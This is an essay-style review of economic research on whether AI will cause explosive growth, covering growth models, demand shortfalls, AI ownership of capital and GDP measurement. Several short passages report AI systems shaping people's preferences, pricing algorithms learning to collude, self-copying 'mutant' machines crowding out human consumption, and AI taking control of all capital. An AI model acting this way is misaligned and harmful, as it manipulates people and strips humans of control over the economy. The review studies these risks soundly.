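TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into improvements common to all tasks and the gain from machines improving faster than people. They start from the growth of labour's effectiveness, which was 2.3 percent a year. Some of this came from automation itself, since workers who leave automated tasks add to the labour in the remaining ones. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect is worth 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, which leaves −0.1 points for improvements common to all tasks. The machines' advantage must then account for 1.3 points of TFP growth. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

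No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how automation progressed. For car making, they asked it to list 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today, such as attaching tyres, and to estimate how automated each one was in seven separate years from 1957 to 2017. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

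They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, because machines would have kept getting better at the same few tasks while the tasks left to people held back output. About 87 percent of the TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 57 percent of later TFP growth in car making, 50 percent in both retail and software, and 20 percent in computers. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives their overall answer as "around half", which is closer to these industry figures than to the 87 percent.

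With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57 percent rather than 87. With 0.5, it is 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The 87 percent also depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates for automation. If automation really happened at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't report the loss for that case, but such a small advantage could explain hardly any of the growth. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The printed instructions for car making mention "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, apparently left over from the agricultural version.

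### Two simulated futures

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a loop in which output funds research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They assume ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, AI continues the patterns of the past. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth. They ran three versions, in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks, the human share shrinks towards zero, or machines eventually do everything. The three paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year in the first version, approaches 19 percent in the second and explodes in the third.

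Even the 19 percent figure is sensitive to small changes in one estimate. It comes from the formula Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1 percent a year and Φ is the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti estimate at 0.95. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and if it were 1 or more, growth would explode. Nobody can estimate Φ precisely enough from past data to distinguish these cases, and all of them are compatible with decades of slow change.

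In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But simulated growth in 2020 is 4.2 percent, about twice the real trend, so the American economy has not been on this path.

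The projections changed between the January draft and Jones's slides from May. In the simulation based on past patterns, projected income for 2060 went from 19 percent above trend to 15 percent above. In the fast simulation, which the slides rename "Moore's Law everywhere", projected growth in 2040 went from just under 10 percent to 13 percent. The first forecast has barely moved, but the fast one is evidently sensitive to details of the calibration.

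### A model with weaker bottlenecks

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, an Epoch AI model in which growth takes off much sooner. In GATE, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

GATE also has bottlenecks, but they are weaker. Its substitution parameter of −0.65 means an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, about twice the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. If 30 percent of tasks became free and nothing else changed, output would rise by 73 percent with GATE's elasticity and by 17 percent with Jones and Tonetti's.

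The speed of automation matters just as much. Jones and Tonetti's 81 percent includes tasks that machines took over long ago, while GATE starts from the work people do now. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines would need about 21 years to take over 30 percent of that work. In GATE, AI can do it within a few years. Spreading the same gains over 21 years or five gives very different growth rates:

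| Time to automate 30 percent of human tasks | Extra growth per year, elasticity 0.3 | Extra growth per year, elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 years | 3.1% | 11.6% |

The table leaves out new investment, which accounts for much of the remaining gap. GATE calculates the best amount to invest, which for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The five technology companies that Wachter and Wachter studied spent $381 billion that year. The model also assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it, and it doesn't require anyone to build robots for physical work.

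Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* similarly argues that automating only some tasks can produce a short period of explosive growth if the automation happens within about ten years, even when the remaining human work limits how much the economy can eventually produce.

Potlogea and Ho did not believe GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027, so they added obstacles to the model. They assumed that AI firms capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers never change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. They conclude that nobody should be very confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. This is reasonable, but they didn't test slow adoption or a shortage of robots, which sceptics consider the most important obstacles. But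 GATE also leaves out growth in TFP, which would make the acceleration faster.

The model recommends investing 65 times what the largest investors spent. Potlogea and Ho take this gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that investors may instead see something the model lacks. With a gap this large, the model probably does lack something important.

### Whether the last tasks will stay human

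Coey objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, so researchers can't concentrate on the bottlenecks. In reality, the scarcest tasks earn the highest returns, so firms have the most to gain by automating them. Coey would also add digital workers to the model, as a kind of labour that firms could increase by investing, and let machines help people with bottleneck tasks as well as replace them.

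The point about researchers' incentives seems the strongest of these. Jones and Tonetti's simulation speeds up every machine, but it doesn't direct more effort to the tasks that hold output back. Adding digital workers would make less difference than it seems, because capital in the model can already do any task at which it is cheaper than a person. Another kind of machine would speed up growth only if it could do tasks that existing machines can't.

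The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes its timing, and in July 2026 predicted growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger thinks robots will soon be able to learn physical jobs in general, and mainly for that reason expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another.

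The elasticity would still matter once the weak links were no longer human labour, so this view is not quite right. If energy became the bottleneck, a low elasticity would still make it a severe one. But machines can build power stations, whereas they can't increase the number of workers, so an energy bottleneck could ease much faster than a labour bottleneck. The blogger's argument is weaker when it extends AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work. Better software has improved robots' dexterity, but the blogger also says that ordinary hardware engineering now limits their progress.

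If the blogger is wrong about even a few essential jobs, the effect on growth could be large. Suppose machines made 95 percent of the economy free and people had to do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.3, and nobody moving between tasks, output would rise 3.6-fold and then grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining work. With GATE's elasticity, output would rise about a hundredfold before growth slowed to that rate.

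### Ability without growth

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest case so far of AI ability rising sharply without a matching rise in output. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that AI's capabilities are already exploding, citing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, a result about the equations for fluid flow.

Spending on mathematical research is tiny, so the formula predicts little immediate effect on GDP. Even if it were 0.1 percent of the economy, which is surely too high, unlimited free mathematics would raise output by only about 0.04 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. New theorems could eventually add far more to output by improving chips, medicines or software, but engineers and firms would have to find those uses and then make the products.

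Solving problems is only part of mathematics. Mathematicians can read and absorb only so many proofs a year, however fast AI produces them.

High scores on tests can also exaggerate how much useful work AI will do. Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. But an exam has a clear problem and a way to mark the answer, while a software engineer's job also includes finding out what customers need and deciding what to build.

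Jones uses the self-driving car to show how long the remaining weak links can take to automate. More than 20 years after DARPA, an American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles, people still do most of the driving.

American productivity figures showed no acceleration by 2025. Total factor productivity grew 0.8 percent that year, below the average of 1.2 percent for private business since 1950. One year's figure is noisy, though, and this one predates most of the advances of 2026.

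### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Despite the explosion in capabilities, Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and they have bet money against growth of 15 percent by 2033. Nothing in standard theory rules out faster growth, they say, but it would require all of the following:

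1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Fast automation is the hardest of these to achieve by 2040. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year for a decade, output would end up 2.1 times as large as it would otherwise be. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no new investment, that would require tasks worth 83 percent of all spending to become free, or 41 percent if all the displaced workers and machines were equally productive elsewhere. Even automating half of the remaining human tasks in ten years would require automating about 7 percent of those still left each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this rate has been 1.7 percent for private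 business since 1950 and 4.2 percent for the computer industry. AI could exceed both, but it would have to do so in construction, nursing and transport as well as in programming.

Continued spending matters because GDP growth is roughly the average growth of each kind of output, weighted by its share of spending. If AI services grow by 50 percent a year and receive 20 percent of spending, they add 10 percentage points to GDP growth, but if falling prices cut their share to 5 percent, they add only 2.5. Spending on computers has followed this pattern since 2000. Moll and Imas expect people to keep buying things that machines can't fully produce, such as personal care, and things that need scarce physical inputs. If robots could do most physical work, spending would be much more likely to stay on what machines produce, because there would be fewer other things to buy.

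It is less clear that a lack of buyers would stop growth. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output, and that the shrinking consumer market could leave AI innovators with too little return. But consumer spending can grow even as its share of output falls. If output doubled while that share fell from 80 to 50 percent, consumer spending would still rise by a quarter. Weak demand would discourage innovation if the share fell faster than output grew, or if innovators expected it to. So far firms are investing, though far less than would be optimal in the GATE model.

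Cyber incidents would need to be very large, or to happen every year, to turn double-digit growth into single-digit growth. Damage on that scale is more plausible than it sounds because of weak links, which Jones warns may speed up AI's harms while delaying its benefits. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited software would add 0.9 percent to output, but losing half of all software would cut output by 3.3 percent, and losing nine tenths would cut it by about half. These figures assume that nobody could work around the damage. In practice firms would restore backups and return to older methods, so most of the loss would probably be temporary.

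The case for explosive improvement in technology rests on the research loops discussed in the last section. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at automating just 13 percent of tasks in every sector. Once AI crosses such a threshold, growth will eventually accelerate without limit, but it may not reach 10 percent soon. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, the economy starts well past the threshold, and income still takes about 40 years to become infinite.

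Moll and Imas are probably too strict in requiring all five conditions. They show that a textbook model can produce a short explosion in growth just by letting capital replace labour, and in Korinek and Suh's model full automation produces growth of 18 percent a year without any automated research. The conditions also tend to hold or fail together, since AI able to run a building site could probably do most laboratory work too. Slow automation of physical work alone would keep growth below 10 percent for the next decade. But a general-purpose robot that firms could mass-produce cheaply would undermine several of Moll and Imas's objections.

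## Consumers, property and GDP when machines also decide

One of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth is that someone buys what the machines produce. Most economic models have this condition built in because they treat people as the final consumers of everything an economy makes. They usually also assume that people's preferences are their own, that property is secure and that separate agents trade with one another. Economists rarely mention these assumptions because, until now, only people could want things, own things and make decisions.

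### Whether an automated economy would lack buyers

If AI takes over most work, workers may have little to spend. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column from Senator Sanders's office, asks where the demand for AI would then come from. In a viral essay described by Brady (2026), James Van Geelen of Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah imagine white-collar workers losing their jobs while the owners of computing power grow rich. They call the result "Ghost GDP", which Fortune (2026) explains as output that benefits those owners but never circulates among consumers.

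Economists often reply with Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* traces the law to an 1803 treatise and explains that anyone who produces something can exchange it for what someone else produces. If a machine makes goods that sell for $100, its owner, suppliers and workers together receive $100 to spend.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) applies Say's law to AI. It argues that AI firms can't earn billions unless someone pays them, and that falling prices make the money people already hold worth more. It concludes that most people could afford a great deal. This conclusion doesn't follow from Say's law, which would also hold if the buyers were other firms or a few very rich people.

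Owners can consume their income or invest it. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, imagines an island with 10 owners who don't invest and who each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. The island's 100 workers use the owners' nets and ladders. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and fish becomes cheaper for them. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day in total, so the machines produce no more than that, although they could produce 10,000.

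In Imas's numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, owners spend 20 cents, and households also spend a fixed total of 38 whatever their income. If workers receive 60 percent of income, an extra dollar leads to 62 cents of spending, and output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. If their share drops to 5 percent, an extra dollar leads to only 23.5 cents of spending. Even if lower prices raise the fixed spending to 40, output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

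This calculation leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of that output, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable uses for the money. Full automation could provide those uses. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, capital each year produces half its own value, a tenth of the capital wears out, and the economy grows 18 percent, so investment must be (0.18 + 0.10)/0.5, or 56 percent of output. Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel.

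**Governments** can tax owners and spend the money or give it to people. Imas suggests a fund like Alaska's that would give everyone a stake in capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) warn in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a fixed payment would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. If average income is $50,000 and grows by 18 percent a year, a $10,000 yearly payment falls from 20 percent of average income to under 4 percent in ten years.

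AI systems might also spend money on projects. Byrnes argued that demand for AI work would keep growing. A commenter objected that under Say's law the extra demand must come from extra production. Byrnes replied that a growing human population produces and buys more, and that a growing population of AI systems could do the same.

Another commenter pointed out that people want some things for their own sake, and asked how an AI system could. Byrnes answered that it could have an ambitious goal, such as curing cancer. People have such goals too. Jeff Bezos, for example, spends about $2 billion a year on his rocket company, and an economy would not collapse if everyone spent their spare money this way.

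The commenter replied that it depends on whose money it is. If all listed companies announced that they would put all their funds into rockets without expecting a profit, their shareholders and lenders would face huge losses. But the companies would still buy steel and fuel. Similarly, AI projects could provide plenty of demand without benefiting the people who thought they owned the money.

### When demand could still fall short

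Say's law is most reliable once prices, wages and interest rates have had time to adjust. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which this adjustment is slow. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save more of their income as they get richer. Automation shifts income from workers to owners, so consumer spending falls. Firms expect weak sales and invest less, and output falls even though productivity has risen.

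A central bank can turn this slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, but Fornaro and Wolf identify two obstacles. Full employment requires lower real wages, and because employers rarely cut pay in money terms, real wages fall through inflation instead. Later, the interest rate needed for full employment may be below zero, and the central bank can't cut that far. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, but they find that employment subsidies would help with both problems.

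Competition could worsen a shortage of demand. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) study firms whose workers are also their customers. Suppose that replacing a worker saves a firm $20 but costs its industry $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the industry, the firm loses only $3.50 of those sales and gains $16.50 overall, while its rivals lose the other $31.50. If every firm does the same, each loses $15 per worker it replaces.

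The model covers a single industry, and in its basic version the owners buy nothing from it. The problem is smaller if they do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect that adding other industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers would buy less from all of them. But a larger model would also include more of what owners and AI firms buy, so the problem could be larger or smaller overall.

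A lack of buyers could therefore cause a serious slump during the transition, especially if governments respond badly, but it is much less convincing as a permanent limit on growth. Imas describes a slower danger, from a model by Benzell and colleagues, in which low wages leave younger generations with too little to save, so the economy's capital shrinks.

### AI systems that own capital

Kulveit asks what happens if AI systems own capital and have goals of their own. Economists normally treat profit as a step towards someone's consumption, but an AI system could reinvest its profits forever.

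AI agents could begin to own property because of liability law. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider making AI agents legal persons, as companies are, so that people can sue them. Each agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize.

Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines are "mutants" that multiply faster than the rest, and nobody can perfectly tell them from machines that work properly. The market fails even though no machine intends harm. The mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero while machines keep making machines.

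According to the first welfare theorem, a central result of economics, a competitive market under certain conditions leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier (2026) points out in *Post-AGI Economies* that the theorem depends on who counts as "anyone". An AI system could be a tool, a delegate acting for a person, an agent with interests of its own, or a conscious being whose welfare matters for its own sake. A distribution of goods that is efficient when only people count could therefore be inefficient if some AI systems count too.

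A companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), examines the second welfare theorem, which says that a government can redistribute wealth and then leave the rest to markets. AI systems that copy themselves would complicate such redistribution. If a government gave every legal person an equal grant, for example, an AI system that made ten copies of itself could collect eleven grants.

### Preferences that someone else can shape

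Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how well the economy satisfies them. Kulveit compares people living alongside far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can often change them just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Sales would rise, and an economist who infers what people want from what they buy would conclude that people were better off.

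Even an AI system that only tries to carry out its user's wishes could distort prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that independent, unbiased mistakes by shopping agents would largely cancel out in a big market. Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge what a product is worth to their users by about $10 in a random direction. Their average error is about 30 cents. If all 1,000 users rely on copies of one agent with the same flaw, the average error is $10, and the product's price no longer reflects what people want.

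Shopping agents could also benefit consumers by comparing more products and making sellers compete harder. To limit manipulation, Kulveit suggests laws that protect adults from some kinds of influence, as laws now protect children. A commenter on his essay noted that liberal societies already restrict some addictive products without giving up free choice in general.

### Property that rests on enforcement

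Most models assume that owners keep what they own. Kulveit points out that a property right is often just a database entry, valuable because a state is able and willing to enforce it. Byrnes adds that introductory economics shows why trading is better than isolation, but not why it is better than taking what someone else has. A forecast that people will live on dividends from AI companies is therefore also a forecast about who will control the courts, police and armed forces.

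People have sometimes traded without much help from a state. Hadfield and Koh mention the merchants of the commercial revolution, who kept records of past behaviour and excluded cheats. But a reputation for honesty is valuable only to someone who wants to keep trading, so these methods would give people little protection from AI systems that no longer needed anything from them.

### Copies that may not trade

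*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* treats AI systems as a growing population that buys and sells. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* questions whether they would trade at all. People need prices and contracts because they can't read each other's minds or copy each other's skills. If one copy of an AI system learns contract law, it might simply send what it has learned to the others, so the copies could be more like a single mind than a market.

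Commenters on the essay gave several reasons why copies might still behave separately. Each copy can hold only a limited amount of information at once, so one may have to specialise in a hospital's records and another in a shipping company's accounts. Copies that keep learning on the job may change so much that they can no longer share skills easily. They may also have reason to distrust each other, since a capable AI system could be good at fraud. Two identical systems may also work for owners with opposing interests.

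Copying also matters for the size of firms. Firms exist because managing work internally is sometimes cheaper than buying it from outsiders. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that coordination becomes harder as firms grow, which limits their size. AI could reduce the costs of both managing work internally and buying it from outsiders, as Kulveit notes, so firms might become larger or smaller. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants operating across many industries.

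Having many firms might not guarantee competition either. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, as well as evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

### How far existing economics can cope

Economists have studied most of these problems before. In slave economies, the law treated people as property, which blurred the line between labour and capital. Researchers have modelled how parents shape their children's preferences, though Kulveit wonders whether anyone has applied this work to AI. Legal identity has changed too. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to make taxation easier, and that companies are already artificial persons. But few growth forecasts draw on this research.

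AI systems might also remain legally owned tools. Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every agent to be registered to a person or company that answers for its actions. If the agent's income also belonged to that person or company, standard models would need much less revision. But owners could lose control while keeping legal title. Growiec and colleagues suggest that competition may push managers to increasingly hand decisions to AI. Legal ownership also would not stop AI systems from shaping people's preferences or making the same mistakes as each other.

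### Who benefits from growth

Growiec and colleagues describe five possible economies without new redistribution:

| What AI does | What is scarce | Who gains from growth |
|---|---|---|
| Remains a tool | Human thinking | Workers and owners of capital |
| Fully automates some essential tasks | Human work on the other tasks | AI owners for a time, then workers and owners of capital |
| Can do every essential task | Computers and robots | The people who own them |
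| Also owns capital | Computers and robots | Increasingly the AI systems |
| Takes control of all capital | Computers and robots | AI systems, with people receiving whatever the systems allow |

Once nearly all income goes to the owners of computers and robots, inequality depends on who owns capital, and ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues report 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

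If AI systems own capital too, inequality among people may eventually fall, because the people who own capital receive less and less of the gains. The inequality figures would improve while humanity's share of the economy shrank towards zero. Growiec and colleagues note that, for people in a given country, income going to AI systems is like income going to foreign owners.

### What GDP would miss

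Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces. It includes new machines and buildings as well as what people consume, but it doesn't separately count inputs such as the flour in a loaf of bread. To calculate real growth, statisticians weight each product by its price, so something that becomes nearly free soon has little influence.

Suppose that AI makes legal advice 99 percent cheaper and people use ten times as much of it, while nothing else changes:

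| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a consultation | $100 | $1 |
| Number of consultations | 10 | 100 |
| Spending on consultations | $1,000 | $100 |
| Spending on everything else | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Consultations' share of GDP | 10% | 1.1% |

Output has grown by 90 percent at the old prices, from $10,000 to $19,000, but by 1 percent at the new prices, from $9,010 to $9,100. The official American method takes a geometric average of the two, which gives 39 percent. Someone who would have paid $50 for a consultation and now pays $1 gains $49, which GDP doesn't record.

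Imas reports that the real price of lighting fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and that lighting became a tiny share of the economy. GDP therefore understates progress that is concentrated in a few products. If the output of all products grew at the same rate, their shares of the economy would not change and real GDP would grow at that rate too.

GDP can also overstate what people gain. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which people consume $80 and invest $20. Later, it produces $1,000 at the same prices, but AI systems that own most of the capital use $940 to build more data centres, power stations and robots, leaving people with $60 to consume. GDP has grown tenfold, but people consume a quarter less. If people owned the new capital, they could choose to consume more later.

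GDP depends on whether the law treats an AI system as a tool. Suppose an AI system sells $100 of services to households and uses $30 of electricity. If a company owns the system, the electricity is an input and GDP is $100. If the system is a legal person that earns a $30 wage and buys the electricity for its own use, GDP is $130, although nothing physical has changed. Byrnes makes a similar point about slavery, where food for enslaved workers would count as an input, like fuel for a tractor, but would become consumption if the workers were free and bought it themselves.

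Statisticians already subtract income that goes to foreign owners from GDP when they calculate national income. If they also subtracted income that goes to AI systems, the result would show how much people receive, but not whether those people were free to decide what to want.

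## Methods for reasoning about an economy without precedent

No economist has data from an economy in which machines do most of the work, so extrapolating from models fitted to past data is of limited help. Some people instead start from an imagined economy and work out how it would behave. Others accept that the future is unknown and ask what to do, or what to watch, in the meantime.

### Starting from the extreme case

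Assuming that machines can do everything can make the consequences easier to work out than assuming they can do 40 percent of things. In the 2026 draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and treats it as extra labour in a standard growth model. He starts with 100 million AI workers, based on the number of high-end chips likely to exist in 2030, and assumes that the number of AI workers doubles every year. If they all work in the United States, the effective labour force soon roughly doubles every year too.

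When labour earns two thirds of income, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Cunningham's draft gives a rise of only a third. Firms would invest some of the extra output in capital, so output would soon double about once a year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

Cunningham then returns to the reasons to expect less growth. Suppose firms adopt AI so slowly that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of its gap with potential output each year. At that rate, closing half of a fixed gap would take about 20 years. But if potential output doubles every year, actual output still grows by 3.5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second, 21 percent in the third and 56 percent in the fifth, when it reaches almost three times its starting level. Slow adoption therefore delays the boom by only a few years. A preference for human teachers and therapists would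 protect some jobs, but the output of everything else would keep doubling.

The extreme case is also a check on other people's forecasts. Some economists say they expect only modest growth from rapid AI progress because AGI could lower GDP as well as raise it. Cunningham points out that this should make the low end of their forecasts for the rapid scenario lower than the low end of their overall forecasts, but it is higher.

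The weakness is that the premise can contain the conclusion. Cunningham answers the argument from bottlenecks by saying that an economy with bottlenecks does not have AGI yet. This is true by his definition, but the bottlenecks could last for decades. He also takes his yearly doubling from a trend in chips, although many of his AI workers would need robot bodies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls two earlier reports, by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, useful as thought experiments but limited in method, and that description fits Cunningham's essay too.

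### Standard theory and one strange premise

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer becomes cheap. He calls these copies ems and applies standard economics, physics and other sciences to a world that contains them, one topic at a time. He usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation.

His earlier article *Brain emulation economies* (2015) applies this reasoning to cities. When a city's population doubles, output per person rises by about 10 percent, but traffic costs per person rise by 34 percent, which limits how large cities can get. Ems could meet in virtual reality without travelling, so most traffic would disappear while the advantages of size remained. Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few enormous cities. He reasons similarly about growth. Because factories could make workers as fast as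 they make machines, the economy might double every few weeks. Wages would fall close to the cost of running an em, and humans would retire on their investments.

Hanson assumed that when emulated human brains ("ems") arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but other AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code. Hanson's conclusions about growth and wages carry over to this AI fairly well because they depend mainly on workers being cheap to copy. His conclusions about ems' marriages and religions don't carry over, because they depend on ems having human minds.

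Any step in a long chain of reasoning can also turn out differently. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), notes that ems (emulated human minds) would live through years in a single day, so even a small chance of conflict with humans in each em generation would become a large one within a human generation. A 1 percent chance per em generation would compound to 63 percent over a hundred generations, and the comfortable retirees in Hanson's scenario might lose everything.

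### Physical limits

Caplan also wrote that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. One way to look for an answer is to examine physical limits, since habits and laws can change but production will always need energy, materials and time.

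Hanson based his estimate of a few weeks partly on how quickly today's factories can duplicate their own mass. The same calculation for the whole economy gives a much longer doubling time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that American capital is worth 3.5 years of output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. Even if people consumed nothing and there were always enough workers for the new machines, capital could grow by only 1/3.5 − 0.05, or about 24 percent a year, so it would take more than three years to double. To double every month, capital would have to produce its own value about 29 times as fast as it does now.

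Much of the difference is due to houses, offices and roads, which cost a lot compared with what they produce in a year. Hanson expects a faster-growing economy to build things that don't last as long. The 24 percent limit therefore applies to an economy with today's mix of capital, and an economy with a different mix could grow faster.

Limits on energy can also move. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compares ENIAC, an early computer that used about 55 watts for each operation per second, with a desktop computer that performs 10 trillion operations per second on 75 watts. He argues that an economy could in theory cut its use of resources per unit of output as fast as output rises. Computing is an unusually favourable example, though, since making steel takes a minimum amount of energy that no technology can reduce. But limits that hold for every technology,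 such as the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth, are too far away to help with a forecast for the 2030s.

### Three scenarios in one model

In the September 2026 Anthropic Institute paper mentioned in the first section, Korinek and colleagues compare several economic scenarios in a single model. They don't present the scenarios as predictions or assign them probabilities. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how important people expect AI to be, although the paper gives the authors' own views.

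| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
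| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

When people use the same model, those who disagree about the results can find out which input they disagree about. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults for their views on the main inputs, then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who gave a view on all of them. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, very close to the substantial scenario. The gain was 3 percent or less for a quarter of these people and 19 percent or more for another quarter.

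The comparison also shows when a seemingly minor input matters. In the extreme scenario, average pay in 2030 is 10 percent higher than without AI, but this depends on how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. If they respond a third as strongly as the model assumes, average pay is 9 percent lower. If they supply any amount of capital at today's return, average pay is 30 percent higher. Nobody has measured how investors would respond to an AI boom, so we can't use the model to determine whether the average worker would gain.

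Changing a model's inputs doesn't show the effect of what it leaves out. In this model, new ideas make workers more productive but don't help AI automate anything, and physical tasks hold research back. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. The model therefore can't produce an explosion driven by research, as the paper acknowledges. It also leaves out progress in robotics. In the GATE model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, which is the share it performs in the extreme scenario here. The extreme scenario is the highest of three chosen cases, and the true outcome could be higher.

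### Policies that are tolerable in every scenario

Governments have to decide before anyone knows which scenario is right. As AI Frontiers points out, a government that borrows against an AI boom that never comes could face a debt crisis, while one that plans for modest growth could be unprepared for mass unemployment.

A government facing an economy without precedent can use robust decision making, which means looking for a policy that does tolerably well in all the futures it can foresee, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, applied the method to a water agency in southern California. In their simulations, the agency's existing plan became very expensive if the climate dried out. A plan that added conservation and storage whenever shortages approached avoided most of the expensive outcomes.

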